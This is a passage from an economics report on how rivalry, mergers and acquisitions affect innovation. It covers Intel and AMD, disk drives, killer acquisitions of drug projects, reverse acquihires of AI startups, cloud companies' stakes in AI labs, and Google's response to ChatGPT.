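The result depends on who is buying. If first-time buyers arrived much faster than they did, Intel without a rival would innovate more slowly than Intel and AMD in competition, because it would depend less on selling upgrades. In other simulations, two equal firms innovate faster than one if customers care a lot about quality and little about price, but the preferences estimated from the data are far from that range.

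The effect of a rival is less clear when the product does not last. When Goettler and Gordon simulated processors that lose quality with age, innovation slowed, and it slowed more with two equal firms than with one. Customers who stop paying for an AI subscription keep nothing, so Intel's reason for improving its product without a rival does not directly apply to a company that sells subscriptions. The simulations do not show whether such a company would innovate faster or slower alone.

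The simulation with an identical rival seems to contradict the race models, in which firms try hardest when they are level. Firms with equally good processors compete so fiercely on price that each earns less from an improvement. Technology sharing also matters. When Goettler and Gordon removed it, the leader behaved much as race theory predicts, trying hardest when its rival was one step behind. With sharing, the leader eased off as the rival approached, because a firm that lost the lead could expect to regain it. The leader was worth $75 billion more than the follower with sharing and over $300 billion more without it.

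But average progress was even slower without sharing, because a rival that fell seven steps behind gave up and the leader then innovated less. Two equal firms innovated faster than Intel alone only when they shared a moderate amount of technology, enough to keep the trailing firm competing without making the lead worthless.

### Too little competition, or too much

Goettler and Gordon studied one market, but in 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues compared many British industries. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest in industries with moderate competition and lower at both extremes, so a graph of the two looks like an upside-down U.

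*Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* (Wu, 2011) summarises their explanation, which depends on whether firms are level. Suppose a firm with a clear lead earns 8 and the follower earns nothing. In a sheltered market, two level firms might earn 4 each, so pulling ahead and catching up would each add 4. In a fiercely competitive market, level firms might earn only 1 each, so pulling ahead would add 7 but catching up only 1.

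In the fierce market, level firms therefore try hard to pull ahead of each other. Once one succeeds, the other has little reason to catch up, and the industry is left with a clear leader and little innovation. In the sheltered market, followers catch up, but level firms have less reason to pull ahead again. When competition is moderate, the incentives to catch up and to pull ahead both remain strong enough to keep firms innovating.

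Since a successful invention can itself raise a firm's profit margin, Aghion and his colleagues used changes in government policy that altered competition independently of firms' inventions. Goettler and Gordon still call the evidence only suggestive. They also point out that firms at the frontier do not invest in the 2005 model, whereas in their own model the leading firm keeps trying to improve.

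A rival may also influence incumbents before it has taken any customers. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) used British data to examine how incumbents responded when foreign firms set up operations in their industry. The threat of entry led incumbents to innovate more in industries close to the world's technical frontier, but discouraged innovation in industries far behind it. An incumbent near the frontier can hope to survive an advanced newcomer by innovating, while one far behind may expect to lose its market even if its research succeeds.

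This is similar to the race in which a distant follower quits, except that the firm giving up is already established. It also means the same newcomer could speed up innovation at one incumbent and slow it at another. But the study compares industries, so it gives only indirect evidence about a leader and a laggard in the same market.

### When a dozen disk drive makers became three

The hard disk industry went from about a dozen makers to three between 1996 and 2016, mostly through mergers. Igami and Uetake used this consolidation to estimate how the number of rivals affects innovation. When a firm's turn comes in their model, it can leave the industry, pay to improve its technology, offer to buy a rival or do nothing. They inferred the cost of each action from firms' choices, as Igami had done.

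In Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft, the estimated chance that a firm invests in innovation rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. The replacement effect discourages a monopolist from investing, while two or three firms have to worry about being overtaken. Beyond three firms, the chance generally levels off, but the most productive firms still invest somewhat more as rivals are added, and the least productive often invest less. A weak firm facing many rivals may not survive long enough to benefit from its investment.

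Igami and Uetake then simulated different merger rules. A ban on late mergers keeps more firms in the market, but it takes away a struggling firm's chance to sell itself. This makes the industry less attractive to enter and reduces the reward for investing in earlier years. The 2016 draft favoured blocking mergers once five or fewer firms remained. The version published in 2020 concluded that the existing American rule of thumb, which blocks mergers at three or fewer firms, was about right. The choice makes little difference, since the draft estimated that moving the threshold to five would raise the total benefit to buyers and firms by about 0.3%. Allowing mergers all the way to monopoly would have reduced that benefit by about 15%.

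The effects on innovation are smaller. In a 2019 presentation of the study, Igami and Uetake reported an average of 45.5 innovations per simulated history when the authorities allowed mergers to monopoly, 48.8 when they blocked mergers at three or fewer firms, and 50.5 when they blocked them at six or fewer. Rivalry thus increased the number of innovations but barely improved the industry's best technology, whose average level was 13.6 with mergers to monopoly and between 13.7 and 13.8 under the two stricter rules.

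Events after the last mergers fit this picture fairly well. *Mergers and innovation*, a study of the industry's move from five firms to three, tracked research spending, patents, new products and the cost of drives to users. All four measures of innovation improved at Seagate, while the evidence for Western Digital was mixed. Two firms are too few to show what the mergers caused, but innovation did not obviously collapse.

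Igami and Uetake's results for disk drives appear to conflict with Goettler and Gordon's for Intel. A monopolist innovates least in the disk drive study, but slightly more than two rivals in the Intel study. Much of the disagreement could come from how the studies treat customers. In the disk drive model, demand depends on current prices and computer sales, not on the drives people already own. Igami and Uetake justify this by arguing that people replace their computers because of new processors and operating systems, rather than new drives. A monopolist in their model therefore doesn't need to outdo its own old drives. When Goettler and Gordon simulated firms that ignored how current prices affect later upgrades, they also found faster innovation with two firms than with one.

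Wu reports that a 2009 study by Macieira found a different pattern in supercomputers, where innovation by both leaders and laggards rose and then fell as the number of competitors increased.

### What a leader stands to lose

A close rival is most likely to speed up the leader when losing the lead would do the leader serious harm and be hard to reverse. A patent that only the first inventor can obtain creates these conditions, while technology sharing between Intel and AMD weakened them. For AI companies, the advantage of being first is still largely an assumption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing a risk of catastrophe. In this model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by a fixed factor. A three-month lead would give odds of 8 to 1 if the factor were 2, but only about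 1.3 to 1 if it were 1.1, in which case a lab would have much less reason to hurry for the sake of the lead.

Rapid obsolescence also pushes a leader to innovate, because a company that stopped releasing models would soon lose its position. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that newer rival models account for about four fifths of the market share that a leading AI model loses to other products in its first year. But rapid obsolescence shortens the time during which any one lead earns money, so it should speed up a leader's innovation most when each release wins enough customers to pay for itself before the next one arrives, or when one early lead can bring a lasting advantage.

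The industry studies found much smaller effects than the simple race, in which a level rival doubled the leader's speed. Removing AMD changed the pace of innovation by about 4%, and allowing disk drive makers to merge to monopoly reduced the number of innovations by about 7%. These figures come from industries where the loser of one round could usually compete in the next, so they may understate the effect of a rival in a market where firms expect a single breakthrough to decide the outcome.

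A leader that slows down because its rival has fallen far behind does so to save money. The slower pace gives it time that it could use for safety work, but no new reason to pay for that work.

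## When do established firms buy or ally with the newcomer?

An incumbent can sometimes buy or ally with a close rival instead of trying to outpace it. A newcomer with a better technology still has to make, sell and support a product, and the incumbent often already has the factories, salespeople and customers. If the newcomer licenses its technology to the incumbent or sells itself to it, the newcomer avoids the cost of acquiring its own, and neither firm has to cut prices to win customers from the other.

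### What the newcomer can protect and what it lacks

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, David Teece uses the term "complementary assets" for the manufacturing, marketing, servicing and other capabilities that turn an invention into income. The British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was poorly placed to provide, and companies that could provide them did well with later machines.

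How much this matters depends on how easily others can copy the idea. Teece contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which is easy to protect, with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems, which is almost impossible to protect. An inventor with strong protection has time to build or buy whatever it lacks. It can also license the idea if the missing assets are general-purpose, such as the equipment that makes running shoes. Licensing is riskier if one side must invest in something that would be worthless without the other, so the inventor may then prefer to own the assets. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed special repair shops.

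An inventor without strong protection faces a different problem. To sell the idea it has to reveal it, and the incumbent can then use the idea without paying. In a 2003 article, which AcaWiki's *The product market and the market for "ideas"* summarises, Joshua Gans and Scott Stern combined the two considerations into four cases:

| | Newcomer can cheaply build what it lacks | Incumbent's assets are hard to replace |
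|---|---|---|
| Idea is easy to copy | Compete, preferably before incumbents notice (disk drives) | Cooperate, but only with incumbents known to deal fairly (CAT scanners) |
| Idea is well protected | Either can work (speech recognition) | Cooperate (new drugs) |

Gans, Hsu and Stern tested this reasoning on more than 100 startups in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* Startups were more likely to cooperate with incumbents if they controlled their intellectual property and if the assets they lacked were expensive to acquire. Startups backed by venture capitalists were also more likely to cooperate, which Gans, Hsu and Stern attribute to the investors making bargaining easier. On this view, many startups challenge incumbents only because they could not safely sell their ideas to them.

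### Compete first, cooperate later

Incumbents may also refuse to cooperate because they doubt the technology is worth having. Qualcomm wanted to license its method for carrying many mobile calls on the same frequency, but sceptics said it would not work, so Qualcomm made phones and base stations itself for several years. Once the method was proven, Qualcomm sold the phone business to Kyocera and the base station business to Ericsson, and went back to licensing.

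In *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*, Marx, Gans and Hsu (2014) looked for the same sequence in speech recognition between 1952 and 2010. They used about 15,000 pages of trade journals and a history of the industry to determine whether each of 579 firms sold products to end customers or licensed its technology to other companies. They counted licensing as cooperation, along with any sale of a firm that wasn't a fire sale. By the early 1980s nearly every vendor claimed 99% accuracy, so incumbents had good reason to be wary.

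Three of the industry's technologies looked disruptive in Christensen's sense. One ran on an ordinary computer, another picked a few key words out of a sentence, and the third let people speak freely instead of choosing from fixed phrases. Marx and colleagues classed a firm as disruptive if it adopted one of these within three years of the technology first appearing. The 118 disruptive firms began with systems that recognised about half as many words as other firms' did. They also started with lower sales per employee but later overtook the other firms.

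Of these firms, 12.7% competed at first and cooperated later, compared with 7.8% of the others. The difference remained when Marx and colleagues controlled for venture funding, founders' experience and other factors, and when they stopped counting acquisitions as cooperation. Disruptive firms were no more likely than the others to switch from cooperating to competing, which suggests that the pattern was more than trial and error.

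However, the 12.7% is only 15 firms. Another 21.2% of disruptive firms cooperated from the start and never changed, so about a third ended up cooperating, compared with 44% of other firms. Disruptive newcomers were therefore less likely to cooperate overall, and most never did. Marx and colleagues also caution that the link between technology and strategy may not be causal, since firms choose the two together.

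Their explanation is that an incumbent can let the newcomer pay to test the technology in the market. The incumbent loses nothing if the technology fails, and can make a deal with the newcomer if it succeeds and becomes easier to fit into the incumbent's own products. Gans concludes in *Do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (Digitopoly, 2013) that the incumbent keeps its lead under these conditions. Waiting in the early years can therefore be sensible, even if it looks complacent, provided the newcomer remains affordable and willing to sell.

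### Buying a project in order to stop it

Marx and colleagues add in a footnote that if incumbents could not make a deal later, they might buy threatening technologies just to shelve them. The earlier monopolist example shows why this can be profitable. The monopolist earns 10 from its old product, would earn 12 from a new one, and would earn 4 if it had to share the market. Suppose a newcomer has a half-finished rival product that will cost another 1.5 to complete and has a 50% chance of success.

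The newcomer would finish the project, because a 50% chance of earning 4 is worth 2 and finishing costs 1.5. A monopolist that owned the project would stop it, because success would add only 2 to its profit, and a 50% chance of that is worth 1. But the monopolist would still pay up to 3 for the project, because without the purchase there is a 50% chance that its profit falls from 10 to 4. The newcomer expects to make only 0.5 after costs, so both would gain from a sale at any price between 0.5 and 3, even though the monopolist would then end the project.

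In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) named such purchases and tried to count them. Their opening example is the drug company Questcor, which sold Acthar, the only drug of its type on the American market, for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition regulators, later accused the company of blocking a challenge to its monopoly.

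Cunningham and colleagues looked for the pattern across the industry by following 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms started between 1989 and 2010. Drug development suits the question because a commercial database records each project's progress even if its owner changes. Another company bought the originating firm in 22% of cases. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with one of the buyer's own, meaning that both treated the same condition by the same biological mechanism.

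Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, so Cunningham and colleagues checked whether each project showed any development activity in a given year. After an acquisition, the adjusted yearly rate of activity was 23.4% lower for projects that overlapped with the buyer's than for those that did not (13.4% versus 17.5%). Before the acquisition, the two groups had developed at about the same pace. The difference came from projects that stopped immediately and permanently, so the buyers were ending projects, not just slowing them.

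The reduction occurred mainly in markets with few competing drugs, as the theory predicts, because the buyer has more profit to protect in those markets. It also appeared smaller when the buyer's own patent had less than five years left, though this test covered few drugs and its result depended on the method used.

An estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of drug acquisitions are "killers", or between 46 and 63 a year. The calculation assumes that some buyers of overlapping projects always stop them, and that the rest develop them at the normal rate of 17.5%. Overlapping projects are developed at an average rate of only 13.4%, which implies that 23.4% of their buyers always stop them. Since overlapping projects make up 22.7% of acquired projects, killers are 5.3% of all acquisitions. If the normal rate is instead 19.9%, as for projects that nobody acquired, the share is 7.4%.

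Cunningham and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, because a buyer that already knows the disease should be better than others at developing a similar drug. But a different method, based only on projects that never showed activity again, gives a minimum of 29 acquisitions a year. All of these figures also rest on the assumption that the whole shortfall in development was deliberate.

### Did the buyers just recognise bad drugs sooner?

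A company that already works on a similar drug may see sooner than others that an acquired drug will fail. *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* raises this objection and notes that what ultimately matters is whether a drug reaches patients. Buyers with overlapping drugs might stop more projects early and still bring just as many to market. The objection is plausible, since drug companies learn a good deal from the failure of similar compounds.

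Cunningham and colleagues argue against three other explanations. The effect was larger for startups with a single drug, though it should have been smaller if buyers were choosing the best of a startup's projects and dropping the rest. Overlapping buyers did not pay less, as would be expected if the projects had already been failing. Buyers also did not seem to want the startups mainly for their people. Only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer, and those who did produced about 30% fewer patents over the next five years than in the five years before.

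None of this rules out that buyers knew more and so made better decisions after the purchase. But better knowledge does not easily explain the effect of competition, because an expert should recognise a bad drug in a crowded market too. Nor do safety concerns, because a drug's danger to patients does not depend on how many rivals the buyer has. In the main test, though, the difference between crowded and uncrowded markets is only marginally significant.

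The evidence on merger review more strongly suggests intent. American law requires companies to report large acquisitions in advance. For most drug startups, the reporting threshold was about $200 million, adjusted every year. Only overlapping acquisitions clustered just below it. Of the projects in deals up to 5% below the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% in deals up to 5% above it. There was no such difference around a made-up threshold of $150 million.

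These percentages are consistent with one launch among 56 projects and six among 66, so a few drugs could change the comparison. The clustering of overlapping deals is the firmer result, because a buyer that noticed a drug's flaws only after the purchase would have had no special reason to keep the price below the threshold.

Even if all the estimated killer acquisitions are real, stopping them would raise the industry's rate of drug development by only about 4%, or 13 projects a year. It could also discourage some founders who start companies in the hope of selling them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the overall effect on society, though they doubt that killer acquisitions are a good way to encourage invention. They add that the hope of a sale may lead founders to imitate existing drugs instead of looking for new ones.

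It is less clear whether software companies do the same. Barnett (2023), in *“Killer Acquisitions” Reexamined*, argues that there is little evidence of the practice in digital markets, although regulators in several countries have adopted the idea. Cunningham and colleagues themselves note that technology startups have weaker patent protection and that buyers often want the startups' employees. A software company can stop selling a startup's product and still have the startup's engineers work on something better, which a count of discontinued products would miss.

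### Hiring the team without buying the company

Much of what an AI startup knows is in its researchers' heads. The startup can keep a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, on its own servers, but it cannot stop employees from taking their experience elsewhere, especially in California, where non-compete agreements are void. It also needs a lot of computing power and a way to reach customers, both of which the large technology companies have. In Gans and Stern's terms, the startup's idea is only partly protected and the assets it lacks are expensive.

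Since 2024 several technology companies have responded with what commentators call a reverse acquihire, in which they hire a startup's leaders and license its technology without buying the company. The established firm pays the startup a large fee for the licence, which is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can license the same technology to others. The founders and some of the researchers then resign and join the established firm. The startup passes much of the fee to its investors and continues under new management with the remaining staff.

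| Deal | Reported sum | What the buyer obtained | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | A licence, two of the three founders and most of the staff | A small company that turned from its consumer chatbot to business software |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% of the shares, the chief executive and a few colleagues | A data supplier that lost major customers and cut 14% of its staff |
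| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | A licence, the chief executive and some researchers | The product and about 250 employees, whom the startup Cognition took over within days |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | A licence, the founder and several executives | A company still running its cloud service |

Unlike in the other deals, Meta bought shares, though without voting rights. The deals also involved different kinds of business. Inflection had trained its own large models and offered a chatbot that competed with Microsoft's. Scale AI supplied labelled training data to many AI companies, Windsurf made a tool for writing software, and Groq designed chips for running models that others had trained.

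None of the four is a clear killer acquisition. Microsoft put Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products, and his group later trained models that made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI. Cognition kept selling Windsurf's product. Groq most resembles the drug cases because its chips competed with Nvidia's most profitable product, but Nvidia did not shelve the technology. In March 2026, it announced a chip based on Groq's design.

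A deal can weaken competition even if the technology survives. The company that Groq's design was meant to challenge now brings that design to market, and can price it to protect sales of its own older chips. A firm that buys a rival's technology and sells it alongside its own removes a competitor, but outsiders can't point to anything it destroyed.

### Merger review

A reverse acquihire can avoid merger review because of how the deal is structured, whereas the drug buyers seem to have avoided it by keeping the price low enough. Companies have to report large mergers to the American authorities, who can sue to block them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that competition authorities usually look for a new owner in control of the company, which a non-exclusive licence does not create. On paper, Nvidia licensed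 some of Groq's technology and hired some of its executives, both of which are common.

The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to escape scrutiny. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cites the New York Times, the department opened its inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Nvidia replied that Groq's story shows the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. Stanciuc notes that this reply defends the outcome but doesn't explain why the companies structured the deal as they did.

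To win, the government would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger. Groq still exists, other companies can license its technology, and its engineers can work where they like, but all of this could be true of a company that can no longer compete as it did before. A fine would have to be very large to discourage a buyer willing to spend $17 billion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at such hiring deals as well.

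British law is more flexible on this point. In September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger because the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It still cleared the deal because it found that Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

A buyer may want to avoid review to save time, not to suppress anything. Review can take a year or more, and AI models become outdated within months, so a buyer might accept an awkward deal structure just to have the team at work sooner. Researchers can compare drug deals below the review threshold with deals just above it. There are far too few large AI deals for a similar comparison, so regulators have to rely on internal documents and on what happens to the startup afterwards.

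### The cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest AI startups have stayed independent but have taken money from companies that also compete with them. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onwards and owned roughly 27% of the company after it reorganised in October 2025. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google had put in more than $3 billion by early 2025.

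In a typical arrangement, the cloud company invests money in the lab, the lab spends much of it on that company's computers, and the cloud company sells its own customers access to the lab's models. When OpenAI reorganised, it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The lab gets complementary assets it could not have built in time, while the cloud company gets a large customer, a product to sell and a stake in a company that might otherwise only have harmed it.

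A stake in the newcomer also reduces what an incumbent gains by competing with it. If Microsoft takes a customer who would have brought OpenAI $100 in profit, Microsoft's 27% share of OpenAI loses about $27 in value, so Microsoft gains overall only if it earns more than that from the customer. Microsoft also loses less when OpenAI takes one of its customers, because it owns a share of OpenAI's profit. A stake therefore gives the incumbent less reason to protect its old product or to overtake the newcomer.

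An established firm's contract with a newcomer can matter more than its shares in that newcomer, because the contract can obstruct the newcomer's own acquisitions. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal lapsed, reportedly in part because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology and Windsurf did not want its own technology included. Google made its deal with Windsurf's leaders immediately afterwards.

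The FTC began to study these partnerships in January 2024. A year later, its staff reported that the partnerships gave the cloud companies various rights to be consulted, share in revenue and see confidential technical information, and could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers. British regulators concluded that the stakes held by Microsoft, Amazon and Google either gave the companies too little control to count as mergers or fell outside the regulators' powers for other reasons.

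In *Coopting Disruption*, Lemley and Wansley argue that investments of this kind are one part of a larger strategy. In their account, the big technology companies fund promising startups, ration their access to data and networks, support rules that small firms find hard to meet, and buy the startups that still become a threat. Each step can look like normal business, but together they turn a company that might have replaced the incumbent into its supplier. Lemley and Wansley would extend the American ban on one person serving on the boards of competing companies, so that incumbents could not steer startups. They would also forbid dominant firms from denying a company access because it is a threat.

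Their main evidence is that no newcomer had seriously threatened the five largest technology companies in two decades. They wrote in early 2024, and the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic since then weakens the claim, at least for AI. Both labs took incumbents' money and still grew into competitors. Neither lab's growth depended for long on a single incumbent's goodwill, because Anthropic could use both Amazon's and Google's computers, and OpenAI gradually loosened its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft.

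### Do such deals help innovation?

A large company can often do more with an invention than its inventor could. Lemley and Wansley give the example of a breakthrough in image recognition, which Google's parent company could use in its search engine, maps, phone software and YouTube. It could also fund further research from its own profits, without having to convince investors every year or two. If Groq would have needed five years to find factories and customers on its own, Nvidia may have made Groq's chip design available to more people sooner.

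The prospect of a sale also leads to more startups. Investors know that most startups will fail and few will ever go public, so they care about the price an incumbent would pay. Igami and Uetake's merger simulations include a similar effect. If courts treated every licence with a hiring agreement as a merger, some founders might never raise the money to start.

Lemley and Wansley accept that customers sometimes benefit, but think the gains are small improvements to existing products. A company with a large search business will use a language model to improve search, while an independent lab might have built something that made search unnecessary. This loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe the product the independent company would have made. The drug study avoids this problem by comparing similar projects under different owners, which is seldom possible with AI labs.

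Reverse acquihires may also weaken the incentives they are supposed to support. In an ordinary sale, every employee with shares gets part of the price. When the leaders leave as part of a licence deal, the other employees may be left with shares in a company that has lost its best people. Some of Windsurf's staff expected nothing until Cognition bought the rest of the company and gave them all a share of the proceeds. If employees often lost out in these deals, engineers would want higher salaries to join a startup, which would make new companies more expensive to build.

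The argument for these deals is strongest when the startup lacks something it could not get elsewhere and the buyer does not sell a close substitute. Google's purchase of a licence from Windsurf fits these conditions fairly well, since Google had many rivals in software tools and Windsurf's product survived. Nvidia's deal with Groq fits them less well, because Nvidia dominated the market Groq was trying to enter.

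### Could a purchase still end the race?

In 2014 Google paid several hundred million dollars for DeepMind, a London lab with one of the strongest AI research teams in the world. By late 2026 investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. The four deals in the table above cost about $34 billion together, roughly 3% of a trillion.

The largest technology companies could afford to buy the lab, since they are worth several trillion dollars and could pay with their own shares. But shareholders would have to believe that the lab was worth more to the buyer than to stock market investors. Some of the extra value could come from combining the two businesses. The rest would have to come from reduced competition, which would add little if other strong labs remained.

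Suppose three incumbents would each lose 3 if a newcomer entered, and the newcomer expects to earn 5. Together they would avoid losing 9 by buying it, but no single firm would pay 5 to avoid a loss of 3. Cunningham and colleagues find in their model that a problem like this may prevent purchases when many incumbents have similar products. Even when a purchase would be profitable for a single buyer, each incumbent would prefer that another paid for it, though the chance that one of them buys still rises with the number of possible buyers.

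A buyer also could not avoid merger review in the usual ways. A trillion-dollar purchase would not escape attention, and a buyer attempting a reverse acquihire would have to hire away much of a workforce of thousands, many of whom own valuable shares in the company they would leave. Regulators might let a technology company absorb a weak lab, as the British authority did with Inflection, but they would be much more likely to oppose the purchase of a leading one.

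Buying one team can create a new competitor. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they were concerned that Google would dominate AI after buying DeepMind. Researchers who dislike a takeover can leave, and investors have been willing to give well-known researchers billions of dollars to start again. Among drug inventors, 78% went to other firms after an acquisition, which suggests that a buyer should not count on keeping everyone.

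One frontier lab has changed owners without changing the number of competitors. SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026, but Musk already controlled both companies. The independent labs have also become buyers. OpenAI, a recent entrant, tried to acquire Windsurf, an even newer one, as one would expect once OpenAI had customers to protect.

An incumbent that wanted to wait and buy the eventual winner, as the speech recognition study suggests it might, has therefore probably waited too long to buy OpenAI or Anthropic. Incumbents can still realistically buy smaller startups that have a useful team or component, and they can still partner with the leaders. These deals change who takes part in the race and on what terms, but several companies are still developing frontier models.

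### Safety work after a takeover

Fewer independent labs could mean less pressure to hurry, and some economic models of AI racing predict lower risk for that reason. But a reverse acquihire does not necessarily reduce the number of teams working at the frontier. Microsoft and Meta both made such deals because they wanted to move faster. Microsoft used the people it had hired from Inflection to start training large models of its own, and Meta hired Scale AI's chief executive to lead a new effort to build "superintelligence".

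A deal's effect on a startup's safety work depends first on who moves to the established firm. Researchers who move get new managers and priorities, while any promises the startup made stay with the startup. Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight months later most of its staff worked for Microsoft. This did little harm in itself because Microsoft had made the same commitments, but a startup's stricter rules could stop applying to its researchers when they join a firm with looser ones.

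DeepMind tried to protect its principles by making an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google. Its leaders later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have given the lab more independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021. DeepMind has continued to publish safety research and has had far more computing power than it could have paid for alone, so the takeover probably gave its safety researchers more resources but less say over how Google uses the results.

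A takeover can also affect safety work at other companies. Scale AI sold training data and also tested AI models, including for dangerous behaviour. After Meta bought its stake, Google and OpenAI reduced or ended their work with Scale because they did not want a supplier so close to a competitor to learn their plans. A lab has the same reason to keep unreleased models from an outside tester that a rival partly owns, even if the tester's staff and methods have not changed.

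If a buyer holds back the absorbed team's product, its motive may be hard to determine. One clue, as with drugs, is whether the product competes with the buyer's own. A buyer that delays only competing products is probably protecting its profits. If it is worried about safety, it should apply the same tests to its own models and let the acquired product go ahead once it passes them.

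## How have the leading AI companies responded to challengers so far?

Google is the incumbent in web search. According to an early 2023 article in The Conversation, it handled 84% of global search traffic and earned 70% of its revenue from search and related markets. But it entered the chatbot market after OpenAI, which released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than 100 million people were using ChatGPT by the end of January, so from 2023 OpenAI also had a position to defend.

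OpenAI kept its lead in users much longer than its lead in technology. In September 2023, its model GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on people choosing the better of two models' answers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's best model then had only a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request.

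As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all at the frontier, so each is an incumbent in the market for the most capable models. The entrants are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which are some months behind and release "open-weight" models that anyone can download and run.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and in 2021 the company demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA but did not open it to the general public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's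 Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes these remarks from the broadcaster CNBC.

That same month, Google's management declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned teams to develop AI products in time for a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, which cites the New York Times. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to all its major services with more than a billion users.

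Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In an advertisement for the launch, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. In April it merged its two main research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that by December the merged group had a model, Gemini, that matched OpenAI's on several benchmarks.

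Google had a lot to lose from chatbots. Advertisers pay it for clicks on links in search results, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click. Microsoft earned only about 6% of its revenue from search, and in February 2023 it put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. According to the article in The Conversation, fear of cannibalization had probably kept Google from adding similar technology to its search engine earlier.

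The reputational risk that Dean described is a separate reason for delay, but it also concerns profit. If its chatbot invented facts, Google could lose the trust of its search users, whereas a startup has little reputation to damage. In a model like Igami's, this risk would appear as a higher cost of adopting the new technology, which could offset much of the advantage Google had in researchers, computers and customers.

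Pichai later gave a similar explanation. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an interview in which he said the chatbot still had many problems and Google would probably have launched it a few months later.

Google ended the delay when a rival launched, even though it had not fixed the faults. Bard made a mistake in an advertisement, and in 2024 Google's AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. A company that was waiting mainly to protect the public would probably have waited longer. But the timing does not prove that Google had been protecting search revenue, because releasing a flawed chatbot also became less risky once millions of people were using ChatGPT and had become more willing to tolerate a chatbot's mistakes.

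The order in which Google introduced its products is better evidence of cannibalization. Mollman (2023) reported that managers at a March 2023 staff meeting presented Bard as something other than search. Bard had its own website, separate from Google's search advertisements. Google did not start showing AI summaries to American search users in general until May 2024, almost 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Google thus launched sooner where it had no advertising revenue to lose. However, concern about errors could also explain this order, since a mistake in ordinary search results reaches far more people than one in Bard.

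By then Google had become more willing to accept mistakes. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that Google's head of search, Liz Reid, told staff the company would not hold back AI features over "occasional problems".

Preemption cannot explain Google's code red, because OpenAI had already entered the market. But OpenAI's entry weakened Google's reason to wait. People could now take their questions to ChatGPT, so Google would lose some searches whether or not it launched its own chatbot.

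### Did AI answers reduce Google's search revenue?

Google has added AI answers to search in two main forms. AI Overviews are summaries above the usual links. AI Mode, which Google introduced in 2025, replaces the page of links with a conversation.

Search revenue has kept growing since then. It rose 28%, from $49.4 billion in the third quarter of 2024 (Axios, *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products*, 2024) to $63.35 billion two years later (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

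| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | $49.4 billion | 12% | 56% |
| July to September 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% | 55% |
| April to June 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% | 53% |
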